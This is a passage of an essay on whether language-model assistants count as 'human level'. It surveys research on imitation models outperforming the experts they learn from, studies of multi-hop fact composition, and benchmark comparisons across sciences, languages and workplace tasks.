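Looser wording often leaves it unclear whether "human level" means the abilities of one person or of many people combined. Chen, Belkin and two colleagues argued in the journal *Nature* in 2026 that current language models already have general intelligence. Their starting point, quoted by the philosophy site Daily Nous in *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?*, is a system that can do "almost all cognitive tasks that a human can ...". If "a human" means any human at all, the tasks include everything that anyone can do, and no one person could do them all. Erika Johnson, who describes the argument for the University of California, makes clear that the four researchers mean an individual and do not require mastery of everything, because no individual has it.

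A definition common in surveys of experts has the same problem. According to *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), "high-level machine intelligence" can "carry out most human professions at least as well as a typical human". But a typical human cannot practise most professions. The comparison makes sense only if it uses a typical surgeon for surgery, a typical accountant for accounting, and so on, which makes the standard another composite of different people.

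### People do not match each other either

Nobody in the example matches anybody else. The chemist scores 65 points higher than the lawyer in chemistry and 58 points lower in law. If having no match made the Assistant more than human, the chemist would be more than human too. *The Relativity of AGI* (2026) goes further and argues that "human-level" has no fixed meaning, because people differ so much in culture, education and access to tools. It also argues that people are not general, because their skills are adapted to a narrow range of tasks. *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues, 2026) also questions whether humans are general.

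A perfect simulation of the chemist satisfies the strong reading because the chemist is a real person, even if nobody else is like them. The Assistant does not copy anyone in particular, but this difference does not settle much. A novelist could invent a chemist who scores 90, 31 and 20, and the lack of an exact original would not make that character superhuman.

It is more useful to ask how close the nearest person comes. If the example included a second chemist, with scores of 89, 29 and 21, the first chemist would have a colleague at most one point behind in any subject. Real professions have many such colleagues. But even with a thousand more chemists, the person closest to the Assistant would still be the lawyer, who falls 55 points short in chemistry.

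This difference can be large. As a rough calculation, suppose there are 33 unrelated abilities and a person is exactly average in all of them. Among eight billion people, the expected number who equal or exceed that person in everything is just under one (8 billion ÷ 2³³ ≈ 0.93), so even a completely average person may have no match. If a match only has to reach the 40th percentile in each ability, the expected number rises to nearly 400. For a character at the 90th percentile in all 33, the same ten-point allowance means a match has to reach the 80th percentile in each, and the expected number of such people is less than one trillionth.

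People who do well on one kind of mental test tend to do well on others, so more people would come close than this calculation suggests. This applies less to specialist knowledge, because someone who spends a year learning chemistry can't spend that time learning law.

None of this makes the Assistant better than people overall. The chemist still gives better answers about chemistry, and a person who remembers last month's work has an advantage over a system that does not. Similarly, when two people are each better than the other at something, neither is better overall.

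With expertise in two or three fields, the Assistant differs from a person only in degree. Some patent lawyers trained as chemists first, and a few people could probably add history. But if each field took five years of full-time study, twenty would take a century. A prodigy who needed only one year for each might learn them all, although their knowledge of the first would be about two decades out of date by the end. Somewhere between three fields and twenty, the human lifespan replaces rarity as the reason the Assistant has no human counterpart.

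## How copying many people can produce something better than each of them

A predictor learns from many people, who know different things and make different mistakes, so it can cover more fields than any one person could master. Two papers study when a model that imitates such a group can do better than every member of it. *Transcendence* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) named this effect and demonstrated it in chess. *A Taxonomy of Transcendence* (Abreu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) described three ways it can happen: the model can cancel out people's errors, draw on whoever knows most about each subject, or combine facts that no one person knows all of.

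### What transcendence means

Both papers use the word "expert" for anyone whose answers the model learns from, including weak chess players. For each question *x*, expert *i* gives answer *y* with probability *fᵢ*(*y*|*x*). Each answer earns a score, and *R*(*fᵢ*) is the expert's average score on a set of test questions. If *f̂* is the trained model, transcendence means that

*R*(*f̂*) > max *R*(*fᵢ*)

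so the model's average is higher than that of the best expert in the group. The comparison covers only the people whose answers the model learned from. A model that learns chess from beginners and beats all of them has transcended, even if it loses to every club player.

A model that transcends has no human counterpart within the group, because an expert who did at least as well as the model on every question would have at least as high an average. But a model can lack a counterpart without transcending. Suppose an assistant scores 80 in chemistry, law and history, and one expert scores 95, 95 and 75. The expert has the higher average, 88, but is not a counterpart because the assistant did better in history.

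Cunningham (2023), in *An AI Which Imitates Humans Can Beat Humans*, had already set two standards for superhuman performance. An AI meets the lower standard if it makes smaller errors overall than the best person, which is transcendence where the group is everyone. It meets the higher one if it also beats a panel that passes each question to whoever answers it best. An AI that beats the panel must do better than everyone on at least some questions, so it exceeds human level even on the weak reading. Cunningham thought imitation could easily reach the lower standard, but the higher one would take more, such as combining information from different people or noticing patterns they had missed.

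### Why a faithful copy cannot beat the best expert

Zhang and colleagues first prove a limit. They assume that every expert is equally likely to answer every question, and that the model has unlimited data and can learn any pattern in it. Training then leads the model to the average of the experts' probabilities:

*f̂*(*y*|*x*) = (1/*k*) Σ *fᵢ*(*y*|*x*)

where *k* is the number of experts. If software picks answers according to these probabilities, the model's expected score is the average of the experts' scores, and an average cannot be higher than the largest number in it:

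*R*(*f̂*) = (1/*k*) Σ *R*(*fᵢ*) ≤ max *R*(*fᵢ*)

With three experts who score 50%, 60% and 70%, the imitator scores 60%.

This is the most defensible form of the human-level claim, since it has no exceptions under these assumptions. But each assumption can fail, and each failure corresponds to one of the three mechanisms. The software may pick answers differently, some experts may write more than others on a given subject, and the test may include questions that no expert ever answered.

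### Errors that cancel out

Suppose a chess position offers seven plausible moves. Every player picks the best move 40% of the time and each of the other six 10% of the time. A faithful imitator also picks the best move 40% of the time.

At a temperature of 1, the software uses these probabilities as they are. At a lower temperature *τ*, it raises each probability to the power 1/*τ* and rescales the results to add up to 1, which shifts probability toward the most likely moves. Near zero, it always picks the most likely move. The table shows how often the imitator finds the best move. In the last column, the best move gets 40% of the players' choices, one wrong move gets 50%, and another wrong move gets 10%.

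| Temperature | Errors spread over six moves | Half of all choices on one wrong move |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40% | 40% |
| 0.5 | 73% | 38% |
| 0.25 | 98% | 29% |
| Near 0 | 100% | 0% |

The players are equally good in both columns. Taking the top choice is always right when their errors scatter, because the best move then gets more support than any other, but it is always wrong when half of their choices fall on one wrong move. Zhang and colleagues describe a low temperature as a majority vote among the experts, although the winning move needs only a plurality.

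A shorter account by Zhang and Malach (2024), also called *Transcendence*, compares this to a chess game in a crowded auditorium. Ben has never played chess, and his opponent, Shannon, is rated 1400. Everyone in the audience is rated 1000 and wants Ben to win, and each person shouts a move before each of his turns. Any one of them would blunder several times in a game, but most of them rarely blunder at the same time. If Ben always plays the loudest suggestion, he plays better than anyone in the audience.

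The vote can improve even on a single expert. Zhang and colleagues prove this for an expert who knows the right answer but sometimes picks at random instead. A copy of that expert, sampled at a low enough temperature, leaves out the random mistakes.

A vote among several experts can be right even when each of them prefers a wrong answer. For example, two players might each choose the best move 45% of the time and a bad move 55% of the time, with a different bad move for each player. Averaging their choices gives the best move 45% and each bad move 27.5%, so the best move becomes the most likely choice.

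Specialists can also outvote people who are guessing. Suppose ten people take a quiz with ten subjects and four possible answers per question, and each person knows a different subject perfectly and guesses in the other nine. On any question, the right answer gets 10% of the votes from the specialist and a quarter of the remaining 90%, or 32.5%. Each wrong answer gets 22.5% on average. Each person scores 32.5% on average, while an imitator that takes the top choice gets everything right. Zhang and colleagues prove the general version of this result. It depends on the guesses being random, but people outside a field often share the same misconception.

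Abreu and colleagues tested voting with invented facts, so that their models could not already have learned the answers. They kept the structure of a database of real facts but replaced the names with fictional ones, which gave them about 25,000 entities and 54,500 facts. Each simulated expert believed a certain share of the facts and held a false version of the rest. With 100 experts who were each right about 20% of the facts, the model answered more than 80% of the questions correctly at a temperature of 0. At a temperature of 1, it was about as accurate as the individual experts.

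The arithmetic is the same as in the chess example. For a typical fact, about 20 experts gave the right answer, while the other 80 gave many different wrong ones. The researchers had drawn each expert's errors independently, so the experiment shows that a language model can carry out the vote, but not how often real people's errors are scattered enough for the vote to work.

### Chess models that beat their teachers

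Real chess games provide a better test, because nobody designed the players' mistakes. Zhang and colleagues collected about a billion games that people had played on the website Lichess between January and October 2023. They trained three models only on games between players rated up to 1000, 1300 and 1500 respectively. Zhang and Malach put the average player's rating at around 1500.

The models learned to predict games as text, one character at a time. Each had 50 million parameters, and none received the rules, a view of the board or the players' ratings. To measure their strength, the researchers had each model play 300 games against Stockfish at three difficulty levels. A model lost the game if it failed to produce a legal move in five attempts.

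At a temperature of 0.001, the models with limits of 1000 and 1300 both reached ratings of about 1500, although one passage in the paper puts the 1000 model nearer 1450. Both were clearly stronger than every player they had learned from. They lost this advantage at higher temperatures, as the theory predicts.

Most of the gain came from a small number of positions. The researchers took 100 games by the model with a limit of 1000 and used Stockfish to estimate its chance of winning after each possible move. Lowering the temperature from 1 to 0.001 raised its average chance from 37.8% to about 40%, but in some positions the gain was more than five percentage points. This fits the idea that weak players often play reasonably until they make one serious mistake, and that the vote removes many such mistakes. Even at the low temperature, the model chose Stockfish's top-ranked move only 30% of the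 time, compared with 23% at a temperature of 1.

The model with a rating limit of 1500 did not play better than the people it learned from. Zhang and colleagues suggest that a player rated 1000 is like a 1500 player who makes extra random errors, but that the same is not true of a 1500 player compared with a 2000 player. To check, they looked at positions that came up more than 100 times and found that people's moves varied less as the rating limit rose, which left less disagreement for a vote to resolve.

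This explanation is plausible, but the measurement does not prove it. The measurement covers mostly openings and endgames, because most middlegame positions occur only once. Players' moves may also become less varied because more players find the good move or because more make the same mistake, and only shared mistakes would make a vote fail. Another possibility is that 1500 is the limit for such a small model without the board as input. Against that, Zhang and Malach report that Maia 1, an earlier model with a different design, learned from players rated 1100 to 1200 and also plays at about 1500.

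The theory assumes that every expert answers every question, but after about move 15 hardly any two games are the same. The vote can work beyond that point only if the model learns which different positions call for similar moves. The survey *Imitation Learning in the Deep Learning Era* (2025) lists learning such general patterns among the main advantages of imitation, because it lets a model respond to situations its experts never faced. Zhang and colleagues found some evidence of such learning when they mapped their model's internal activity, which grouped positions partly by who was winning.

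The failure at 1500 may matter more to the human-level claim than the successes below it. Voting turned weak players into roughly an average one. An assistant that learned from nearly everyone who writes would have to improve on the best people in each field, who make fewer careless errors and may share the errors they do make, as when a whole profession believes the same mistaken theory. Zhang and colleagues say that removing errors is not evidence that a model can find solutions beyond a human expert.

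The researchers also tried lower temperatures on a reading test, in which models with 163 million to 7 billion parameters answered questions about Wikipedia passages. Scores improved, but the researchers did not compare them with the scores of the people who wrote the training text, so the result is better evidence that lower temperatures help than that the models achieved transcendence. In a simpler simulation, five artificial experts sorted data into ten categories using slightly wrong versions of the correct rule. A model trained on their answers beat the best of them when the experts differed enough from one another and the temperature was low.

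### A vote on each token

When an answer is longer than one token, sampling at a low temperature works like a separate vote on each token, rather than one vote on the whole answer. The tokens chosen first can therefore rule out the best answer.

The chess models wrote their moves character by character, so this could happen to them. Suppose the best move in the earlier example is a queen move, which starts with "Q", and the six alternatives are all knight moves, which start with "N". The queen move has 40% and each knight move 10%, so a vote on whole moves would choose the queen. But "N" gets 60% of the votes for the first character, so a model near temperature zero writes "N" and is then committed to one of the six wrong moves.

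*Reasoning with Sampling* (2025) shows that this difference is general. A low temperature favours a token that leads to many unlikely continuations over one that leads to a few likely ones. The paper proposes sharpening the probabilities of whole answers instead, which would favour the queen move. This is hard because there are far too many possible long answers to compare. *A Critical Look at Power Sampling when Test Time Sharpening LLMs* (2026) found that existing methods do not sample accurately from the sharpened distribution with realistic amounts of computing.

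Errors may cancel out less reliably in an essay or a legal opinion than in a chess move, because the same correct answer can be worded in many ways. If a thousand lawyers each worded the right advice differently and a smaller group repeated the same wrong sentence, the wrong sentence would be the most common one.

### Picking the right expert

Voting gives every writer the same weight, but people write more about some subjects than others. Abreu and colleagues mention a chatbot that can talk equally well about cryptography, international law and the novels of Dostoevsky. It could have learned each subject mainly from people who know it, because they write more about it.

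Suppose that a lawyer and a chemist are each right 90% of the time in their own field and 30% of the time in the other. Each writes 90% of the text in their own field, and the other person writes the remaining 10%. A model copies both, answers at a temperature of 1, and takes a test split evenly between the two subjects. On a legal question, it answers like the lawyer 90% of the time and like the chemist 10% of the time, so its chance of being right is 0.9 × 90% + 0.1 × 30% = 84%. Its chance is the same on a chemistry question, so it averages 84% on the whole test, while the lawyer and the chemist would each average 60%.

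| | Law | Chemistry | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lawyer | 90% | 30% | 60% |
| Chemist | 30% | 90% | 60% |
| Imitator | 84% | 84% | 84% |

The imitator is well above both people on average but below each specialist in that specialist's own field. At least one of the two people can match it in each ability, yet neither is its human counterpart. The model achieves this without taking a vote among the experts' answers, only because the experts stay quiet about what they don't know.

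Abreu and colleagues give a condition for this in their Theorem 2.1. For two experts *a* and *b*, let *r*(*a*, *x*) be the score that *a* can expect on question *x*, and let *g*(*a*|*x*) be the share of the text on that question that *a* wrote. The model can transcend only if

E[(*r*(*a*, *x*) − *r*(*b*, *x*)) × (*g*(*a*|*x*) − *g*(*b*|*x*))] > 0

where E is the average over the test questions. In words, whoever is better at a question should usually be the one who writes more about it. On legal questions, the lawyer is better by 0.6 and has a larger share of the text by 0.8, which gives 0.48. On chemistry questions both differences are negative, so the product is again 0.48, and so is the average.

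This number comes from a formula in the proof that adds the imitator's average margins over the lawyer and the chemist, which are 24 percentage points each. The total must be positive for the imitator to beat both experts, but a positive total does not guarantee this, because one margin can be negative.

For example, suppose the lawyer scores 90% in law and 80% in chemistry, while the chemist scores 30% and 70%. The lawyer writes 90% of the legal text and half of the chemistry text. The formula gives 0.24, so the condition holds. But the imitator averages only 79.5%, less than the lawyer's 85%, because the chemist's answers are worse on average in both subjects. At a temperature of 1, an imitator of several experts can't outscore an expert who is the best in every subject.

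How much a lower temperature helps depends on why the experts make mistakes. If the lawyer's errors are random slips, the right answer to every legal question has a probability of 84%, so the model's top choice is always right and the model beats the lawyer at law. If the lawyer instead has fixed false beliefs about 10% of legal questions, most of the text on those questions repeats the lawyer's mistake, and so does the model's top choice. The model then scores 90%, the same as the lawyer. In that case, choosing the right expert and taking that expert's usual answer can raise a model to the level of the best specialist in every field, but not above it.

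Abreu and colleagues tested selection by dividing their invented facts into 5,000 areas and giving the simulated experts different areas. Each expert knew 1% or 10% of the facts. A setting controlled how closely the experts kept to what they knew. At 1, they never wrote about an area in which they got everything wrong. At 0.8, the lowest value tested, they included a fact from such an area one time in five when it came up. With enough experts, the model answered nearly every question correctly, and it did better the more closely the experts kept to their own areas.

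The researchers introduced selection to handle misconceptions that many people share. But the method they describe still replaces each expert's false beliefs separately, so the experts' wrong answers would mostly differ from one another, as before. Part of the model's success may therefore come from voting, and the experiment does not show how well selection works against a single popular myth.

In the lawyer and chemist example, the imitator's accuracy depends on who writes more in each field. If each wrote half of the text in both fields, the imitator would be right 60% of the time, no better than either person's average. If each wrote only 20% of the text in their own field, it would be right 42% of the time. Cunningham says the people who talk most about conspiracy theories, partisan politics and pseudoscience may be the least accurate, and notes that a language model will answer questions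 about astrology like an astrologer.

The wording of a question can lead a model to draw on better sources. In a comment that Cunningham quotes, a blogger observed that asking ChatGPT a more intelligent question gets a more intelligent answer, just as asking a more Spanish question gets a more Spanish one. If a question about a drug uses a pharmacologist's terms, it resembles text by pharmacologists, even if patients write far more about the drug. Cunningham pointed out that if the model is later trained on example answers from paid writers without specialist knowledge, it may lose some of what it learned from specialists.

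Selection can be built into a model, and results from chess suggest that keeping the experts separate is useful in itself. *Mixture of Masters* (2026) describes a chess model made from several copies of a base model, each trained further on one grandmaster's games, with a component that learns which copies to use in each position. It scored higher than a single model made by averaging the copies. It also beat versions of the same size and design whose copies had learned from random mixtures of the games, so the advantage did not come from size alone. These results do not suggest that the model plays better than the grandmasters, because the comparisons were between models and the individual copies were tested against Stockfish's lowest level.

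### Joining facts that no one person knows

Voting and selection work only if someone in the group has the right answer. The third mechanism concerns questions that no expert can answer alone. Abreu and colleagues invented entities such as Glimmerhold, which died in Galadron Abyss, a place whose head of government is Morrathis Voidstrider. Suppose one expert knows only where Glimmerhold died and another knows only who governs Galadron Abyss. Neither can say who governs the place where Glimmerhold died, but a model that learned from both might.

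To test whether a model can do this, the researchers simulated experts who each knew a single area. They trained a language model with one billion parameters on paragraphs of individual facts and on up to 80,000 two-step questions with answers, each combining two facts that one expert knew. The test questions combined facts from different areas, so no single expert could answer them, and the model had not seen them in training.

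The trained model got 34% of the test questions right, although it knew nearly all of the individual facts. Always naming the most common answer of the right type would get 20%. The model's score rose steadily with the number of two-step examples, but these were limited because each expert knew only so many pairs of facts that fit together. Rephrasing the paragraphs of individual facts in several ways raised the score to 37%, while rephrasing the two-step examples made no difference.

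The model improved most when it wrote down the linking entity before answering, getting more than 60% right. Abreu and colleagues point out that this turns the third mechanism into the second. Once "Galadron Abyss" is in the text, the model only has to output who governs it, which one of the experts knows. An assistant that writes out its reasoning can therefore combine two people's knowledge while relying, at each step, on something that one person could have supplied.

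The theory behind the experiment explains why a model might learn to join facts without such help. A model could store every two-step answer separately, or it could store the individual facts and a general method for chaining them. The second solution is simpler if the two-step examples outnumber the facts by enough to offset the added complexity of the chaining method. Training that favors simple solutions will then produce a model that chains facts, and that model will be able to answer new combinations too. The experiment had 80,000 examples and about 54,500 facts, so chaining should have been the simpler solution unless the method was very complex. The model's 34% suggests that real training does not reliably produce this solution.

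Follow-up studies support this doubt. In *Multi-Hop Knowledge Composition is Bound by Pretraining Exposure*, Karmim, Martí and colleagues (2026) trained small models on the biographies of 100,000 invented people, each of whom had a friend and an enemy. The models correctly answered up to 97% of simple questions about a person, but almost none that required a second step, such as when that person's friend was born. Adding two-step examples about some of the people raised the score on new questions about those people to as much as 76%. The score for people who never appeared in a two-step example stayed at 1% or 2% in all nine variations the researchers tried.

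This finding may help explain Abreu and colleagues' middling results, since the entities in their test questions could have appeared in other two-step examples. It also suggests that when people only ever mention a fact by itself, a model may struggle to combine it with others unless the model writes out the steps. Karmim and colleagues leave open whether long natural documents, which often discuss related facts together, provide enough practice at combining them.

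The difficulty appears to come from how the network processes the second fact. In *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained a small eight-layer network on abstract symbols and examined its layers. The lower layers correctly identified the linking entity. The upper layers had to look up the second fact, but they had never learned to do this for facts the network had seen only individually. For those facts, they had only learned to output an answer the lower layers had already found. Changing the network to pass its results through the same layers a second time solved the problem.

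That solution may not carry over easily to ordinary language models. In *Latent Fact Composition under Next-Token Training*, Zhang and Chen (2026) tested three designs for this kind of looped network. Two of them answered nearly all such questions when trained to predict only the answers. When Zhang and Chen trained the networks to predict every token, as developers do with language models, the score rose at first and then fell, even though the networks still retained both facts.

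Larger models can struggle even when they are given both facts. Allen-Zhu (2025), in *Physics of Language Models*, trained base models with up to 8 billion parameters and gave them three birth years, followed by statements such as "Bob was born in the same year as Ann." The models then had to complete a sentence with Bob's birth year, without writing out any steps. No model reliably beat guessing among the three years, which would be right a third of the time. The largest models of the standard type reached about 50%, but adding 500 tokens of unrelated text removed most of this advantage.

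Experiments with invented facts may make the problem look worse than it is for assistants. *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning* (2024) reports that models such as GPT-4o failed to combine two invented facts learned in additional training, but could succeed when one was real. A real fact appears in many contexts in pretraining text, and some of those contexts may have prepared the model to use it as a step in an argument.

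Newer and larger models do much better with facts they already know. *Recent LLMs can do 2-hop and 3-hop latent no-CoT reasoning* tested them on questions such as which element has an atomic number equal to the age at which Nikola Tesla died. The models had to answer without writing out any reasoning. Google's Gemini 3 Pro got 60% of the two-step questions and 34% of the three-step ones right, while Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 got 31% and 7%. So the failures of small models do not set a limit for large ones. But these results are not evidence of transcendence, because a person could easily know both Tesla's age at death and the periodic table, and the test did not compare the models with the people who wrote their training text.

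All of these tests also specify which facts to join. A question about who governs the place where Glimmerhold died already contains the plan for answering it. Colleagues in real research, like the chemist and the historian in the river lawsuit, often lack such a plan, and answering two-step questions does not show that an assistant could make one.

A model would go further if it found something that nobody in the group knew in any form. Abreu and colleagues call this skill discovery and leave it out of their framework. Cunningham imagines astronomers' records that contain a regular cycle no astronomer has noticed. A model that predicts the records well might learn the cycle. If a user asks where Venus will be on 16 June, the model may still answer as an astronomer would, without using the cycle. But if the user writes "On June the 16th Venus was observed to be" and lets the model finish the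 sentence, the model has to predict the observation rather than an astronomer's answer, and may get it right.

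## How broad assistants are across fields and languages

Voting and selection could give an assistant good answers in many fields. To measure how broad today's assistants are, researchers need to compare them with people who have tried the same questions. Most tests include human scores only from specialists in their own subject. To find out whether the Assistant has a human counterpart, researchers also need to know how those specialists do in other subjects.

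### Specialists inside and outside their own subject

GPQA, a set of difficult multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry, is one of the few tests that recorded scores for both experts and skilled people from other fields. The experts had or were working towards a doctorate in the question's subject. *All evaluations*, a guide to the tests used by the AI comparison company Artificial Analysis, gives their score as 65%. The non-experts scored 34%, although they could search the web. Guessing would give 25%, since each question has four options.

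A biologist who scored 65% in biology and 34% in both physics and chemistry would average 44% on a test split equally between the three. OpenAI's September 2026 announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, reports that the model scored 96.0% on GPQA Diamond, a selection of 198 questions. Five other recent models scored between 92.6% and 95.3%.

The comparison is rough because GPQA selected the Diamond questions partly by how people had done on them, keeping those that the experts answered correctly and most outsiders got wrong. This selection pushes expert scores up and outsiders' scores down, so the figures Artificial Analysis lists beside Diamond, 65% for experts and 34% for outsiders, fit the wider question set better. Even so, no plausible correction would raise a biologist's physics score to 96%.

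GPQA is less informative about whether models know more than the best specialist. Its expert score of 65% is an average, so some experts scored higher. Each question's writer also knew the answer, and a test with that kind of answer key cannot show that a model knows more than everyone.

A similar comparison exists for laboratory work with human pathogens. Biologists answered only questions that suited their own specialisms, and a score of 31% was enough to beat the median biologist. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), which describes a recent language model, gives scores from 48.3% to 61% for the 13 models it compares, even though the models had to answer every biologist's questions. The median does not show how the best biologist did, so a specialist may still have matched the models in one area.

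### A score that no person earned

Researchers usually match people to questions because they want a fair estimate of expert ability. *SciPredict* (2026), which tests whether models can predict the results of experiments, matched each person in its human baseline to questions in their subfields. About half of these people specialised in biology, a third in chemistry and the rest in physics. The resulting "human" score therefore combines biologists' answers on biology, chemists' on chemistry and physicists' on physics. Like the score of the chemist, lawyer and historian in the earlier example, it describes a team rather than any one member.

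This kind of composite baseline suits the weak reading of "human level" but is much too high for the strong one, so an assistant can score below it and still have no human counterpart.

*Humanity's Last Exam* (Phan, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) is the widest test of this type, with 2,500 questions in over a hundred subjects. Nearly 1,000 specialists from more than 500 institutions contributed questions, with $500,000 in prizes for the best. The questions include how many paired tendons a small bone in a hummingbird's tail supports, and which syllables in a verse of Biblical Hebrew are closed, according to recent research on how medieval readers pronounced it. Contributors had to write questions that nobody could answer with a quick search and that several leading models got wrong. More than 70,000 attempts produced about 13,000 such questions, which reviewers with graduate degrees then assessed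 in their own fields.

The models' initial scores were low partly because of this filter. GPT-4o got 2.7% and OpenAI's o1 got 8.0%. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* reports that by November 2026 the model of that name had reached 74.2% with tools, compared with 57.2% for GPT-6 Astra.

Phan and colleagues do not give a human score in the body of their paper. Live Science's *Acing this new AI exam* (2026) puts human experts at around 90% in their respective domains, which is again a composite. By a rough calculation, a single specialist might score about 6% on the whole exam. This assumes that the exam has a hundred subjects of equal size, and that the specialist scores 90% in one and guesses in the others. Guessing would add at most five percentage points, because only about a quarter of the questions are multiple choice, with at least five options each. A mathematician would do better, because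 the exam emphasises mathematics. Anyone would do better with a search engine, though GPQA's outsiders scored only nine points above chance with access to the web.

If every contributor answered only their own questions, the group would score close to 100%. Claude Fable 5.2 scores well below that, but almost certainly far above any individual contributor. The Assistant in the invented example also fell between the group and its individual members.

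### Translating through a chain of languages

*Round-Trip Translation Reveals What Frontier Multilingual Benchmarks Miss* (Skorobogat, Prabhu and Bethge, 2026) argues that scores on the same questions in different languages are a poor measure of how many languages a model commands. The paper examined a set of competition mathematics problems translated into many languages. Six models ranked in much the same order on it as on a similar set in English. When one model got problems wrong in French, Russian or Thai, the cause was always faulty reasoning rather than a misread question. Models also did nearly all their reasoning in English, whatever language the user wrote in. Such tests show that a model understands a question in Thai, but reveal little about how well it writes Thai.

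The researchers therefore had models translate 200 English texts through chains of four languages and back into English. The texts included research abstracts, slang, and passages that depend on politeness or on what the speaker implies. Another model compared each final English version with the original and scored it out of 100, deducting 1 point for a minor error, 5 for a major one and 25 for a critical one. A translation passed if it scored at least 80. The table shows the pass rates of Google's Gemini 3 Flash, which came first overall, and Gemma 4 31B, a smaller Google model that came second.

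| Languages in the chain | Gemini 3 Flash | Gemma 4 31B |
|---|---|---|
| Japanese, Korean, Chinese, Russian | 95.0% | 90.5% |
| Romanian, Hungarian, German, Polish | 98.0% | 90.5% |
| Bulgarian, Greek, Turkish, Persian | 98.0% | 86.0% |
| Icelandic, Swedish, Finnish, Lithuanian | 95.5% | 61.5% |
| Chinese, Thai, Vietnamese, Tagalog | 93.0% | 92.5% |
| Hindi, Tamil, Bengali, Punjabi | 95.5% | 90.0% |
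| Swahili, Arabic, Hausa, Amharic | 78.5% | 60.0% |
| Portuguese, Quechua, Spanish, Guarani | 40.0% | 4.0% |

Errors accumulate along a chain, so a single translation is more reliable than these figures suggest. Portuguese and Spanish probably caused few of the failures in the last row. If all of them came from the four steps into or out of Quechua and Guarani, and each step carried the same risk, each step would succeed about 80% of the time (0.8⁴ ≈ 0.41). A known weakness of the method is that a text can pass through stilted Finnish and still return to good English. Still, models' scores on a simpler version of the test closely followed users' ratings of their answers in seven major languages, although that comparison again covered only six models.

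Results for African languages also vary with the amount of available text. According to *AfriSyCo* (2026), models do much worse on IrokoBench, a set of questions that people translated into 17 African languages, than they do in languages with more text. The *African Languages AI Safety Readiness Report* (2026) places Zulu and Hausa in the middle and Wolof among the weakest. It also found that models did worse at translating into African languages than at tasks that mainly require understanding them. It tested fairly old models, such as GPT-4.1. In *AfrIFact* (2026), a test of fact-checking, the newer GPT-5.2 did substantially better than the others, but most models still scored low in Wolof, Twi and Yoruba.

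The Assistant's ability varies widely across the "dozens of languages" it speaks. Millions of people have spoken Wolof or Guarani since childhood, and most of them, without any special training in languages, can easily match the Assistant in their own language and often easily beat it. It still has no human counterpart, because a native speaker of Guarani would also have to match it in Finnish and Tamil.

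### Human polyglots

Some people come close to the Assistant in the number of languages they speak. Giuseppe Mezzofanti, an Italian cardinal who died in 1849, reportedly spoke thirty or more. Most of the evidence comes from visitors who talked with him, and each could judge only a few languages. Derick Herning, a Scot, faced a more systematic test in 1990, when he won a contest in Brussels for the best polyglot in Europe. Native speakers judged him through short conversations in 22 languages.

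Gemini 3 Flash passed at least 93% of the texts on the first six chains in the table, which cover 23 languages besides English. A person like Herning can speak nearly as many languages, but the tasks were very different. A contestant can steer a short conversation towards familiar topics, while a translator has to translate whatever the text contains, including the vocabulary of a research abstract. Mezzofanti and Herning also spent much of their lives on languages. To be a counterpart of the Assistant, either would also have needed expert knowledge of chemistry and law, and enough vocabulary to explain both in Hungarian.

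### Facts that stay in one language

A person who speaks German and Japanese can usually repeat in Japanese any fact they learned in German, but language models often can't. For *ECLeKTic* (2025), Goldman, Shaham and colleagues wrote 384 questions from Wikipedia articles that existed in only one of 12 languages, then translated each question into the other 11. One of their examples is the name of the actor who usually dubs Brad Pitt into German. German websites often mention him, but websites in other languages rarely do.

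Of the questions that Gemini 2.0 Pro answered correctly in their original language, it also answered 65% correctly in another language. For GPT-4o, the figure was 67%. The results depended heavily on the languages. All of Gemini 2.0 Pro's correct answers in German were also correct in Indonesian, which uses the same alphabet, but only 23.5% of its correct answers in Portuguese were also correct in Japanese.

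The models seemed to have more trouble finding the facts than expressing them. When the researchers told the smaller Gemini 2.0 Flash which language the fact came from, its rate rose from 62% to 70%. The rate reached 76% when they gave it the original article's title and 96% when they gave it the relevant text. *When Language Shapes Thought* (2025) similarly found that instructing a model to think in a different language changed which facts it recalled.

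Goldman and colleagues had to assume that a missing Wikipedia article meant the model had seen little about the subject in that language. *Probing Factual Knowledge Transfer with Training Data Interventions* (2026) avoids this assumption by controlling the training text. The researchers removed Persian text about certain subjects, left the English text in place and tested the model in Persian. It scored 39.9% on facts it could have carried over from English, while a model without the relevant knowledge would score about 26%. The model could therefore use some of its English knowledge in Persian, but not most of it.

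A shared script appears to help models carry facts between languages from early in training. According to *Tracing Multilingual Factual Knowledge Acquisition in Pretraining* (2025), a model's recall of such facts in Ukrainian quickly came to follow its recall in Russian. Goldman and colleagues compared seven sizes of the same model and found that the larger ones knew more facts, but the share they carried over between languages levelled off at around 14 billion parameters.

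These experiments used older or smaller models than the best assistants of late 2026, so the gap may now be narrower. Where it exists, it makes the Assistant harder to describe as one widely read speaker. A user who asks in German and then in Japanese may get answers drawn from partly separate stocks of knowledge, even though the character's manner stays the same.

### Strong on exams, uneven at work

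A person who can solve research-level mathematics problems can usually also follow a routine office procedure, but GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a set of such problems, and 41.4% on AutomationBench, a test of business workflows. Scores also vary between professions. On *Xpertbench* (2026), which grades answers to expert tasks against detailed criteria, Claude Opus 4.6 led in law with 66% and in the humanities with 83%, while GPT-5.4 led in finance with 85%. The tasks may not be equally hard, so a lower score in law does not by itself mean that a model is worse at law than at the humanities. No model led in every field, so a user who wanted the best answers would have had to switch between assistants.

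Assistants can fail at tasks that we would expect a person with the same knowledge to manage. ARC-AGI-3 consists of unfamiliar interactive puzzles, all of which people can solve. OpenAI reported that GPT-5.6 Sol scored 94.6% on GPQA Diamond, a set of doctoral-level questions in three sciences, but only 7.8% on ARC-AGI-3, and that Claude Opus 5 scored 93.7% and 30.2%. GPT-6 Astra then scored 99.9% on the puzzles, using a test setup that OpenAI had adjusted. This weakness disappeared within one generation of models, so lists of simple errors soon go out of date.

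Smaller models also do poorly on tasks that most people who can read the language would understand without examples. Many of the models in *AfrIFact* did little better than chance at judging claims without first seeing examples. A few examples raised some scores by as much as 43 percentage points, which suggests that the models had misinterpreted the task.

Developers deliberately add some unevenness across fields. Anthropic sends many biology and cybersecurity questions to older, less capable Claude models instead of Claude Fable 5.2 to reduce the risk of misuse. The user is still talking to the same character, but the model behind it may change with the subject.

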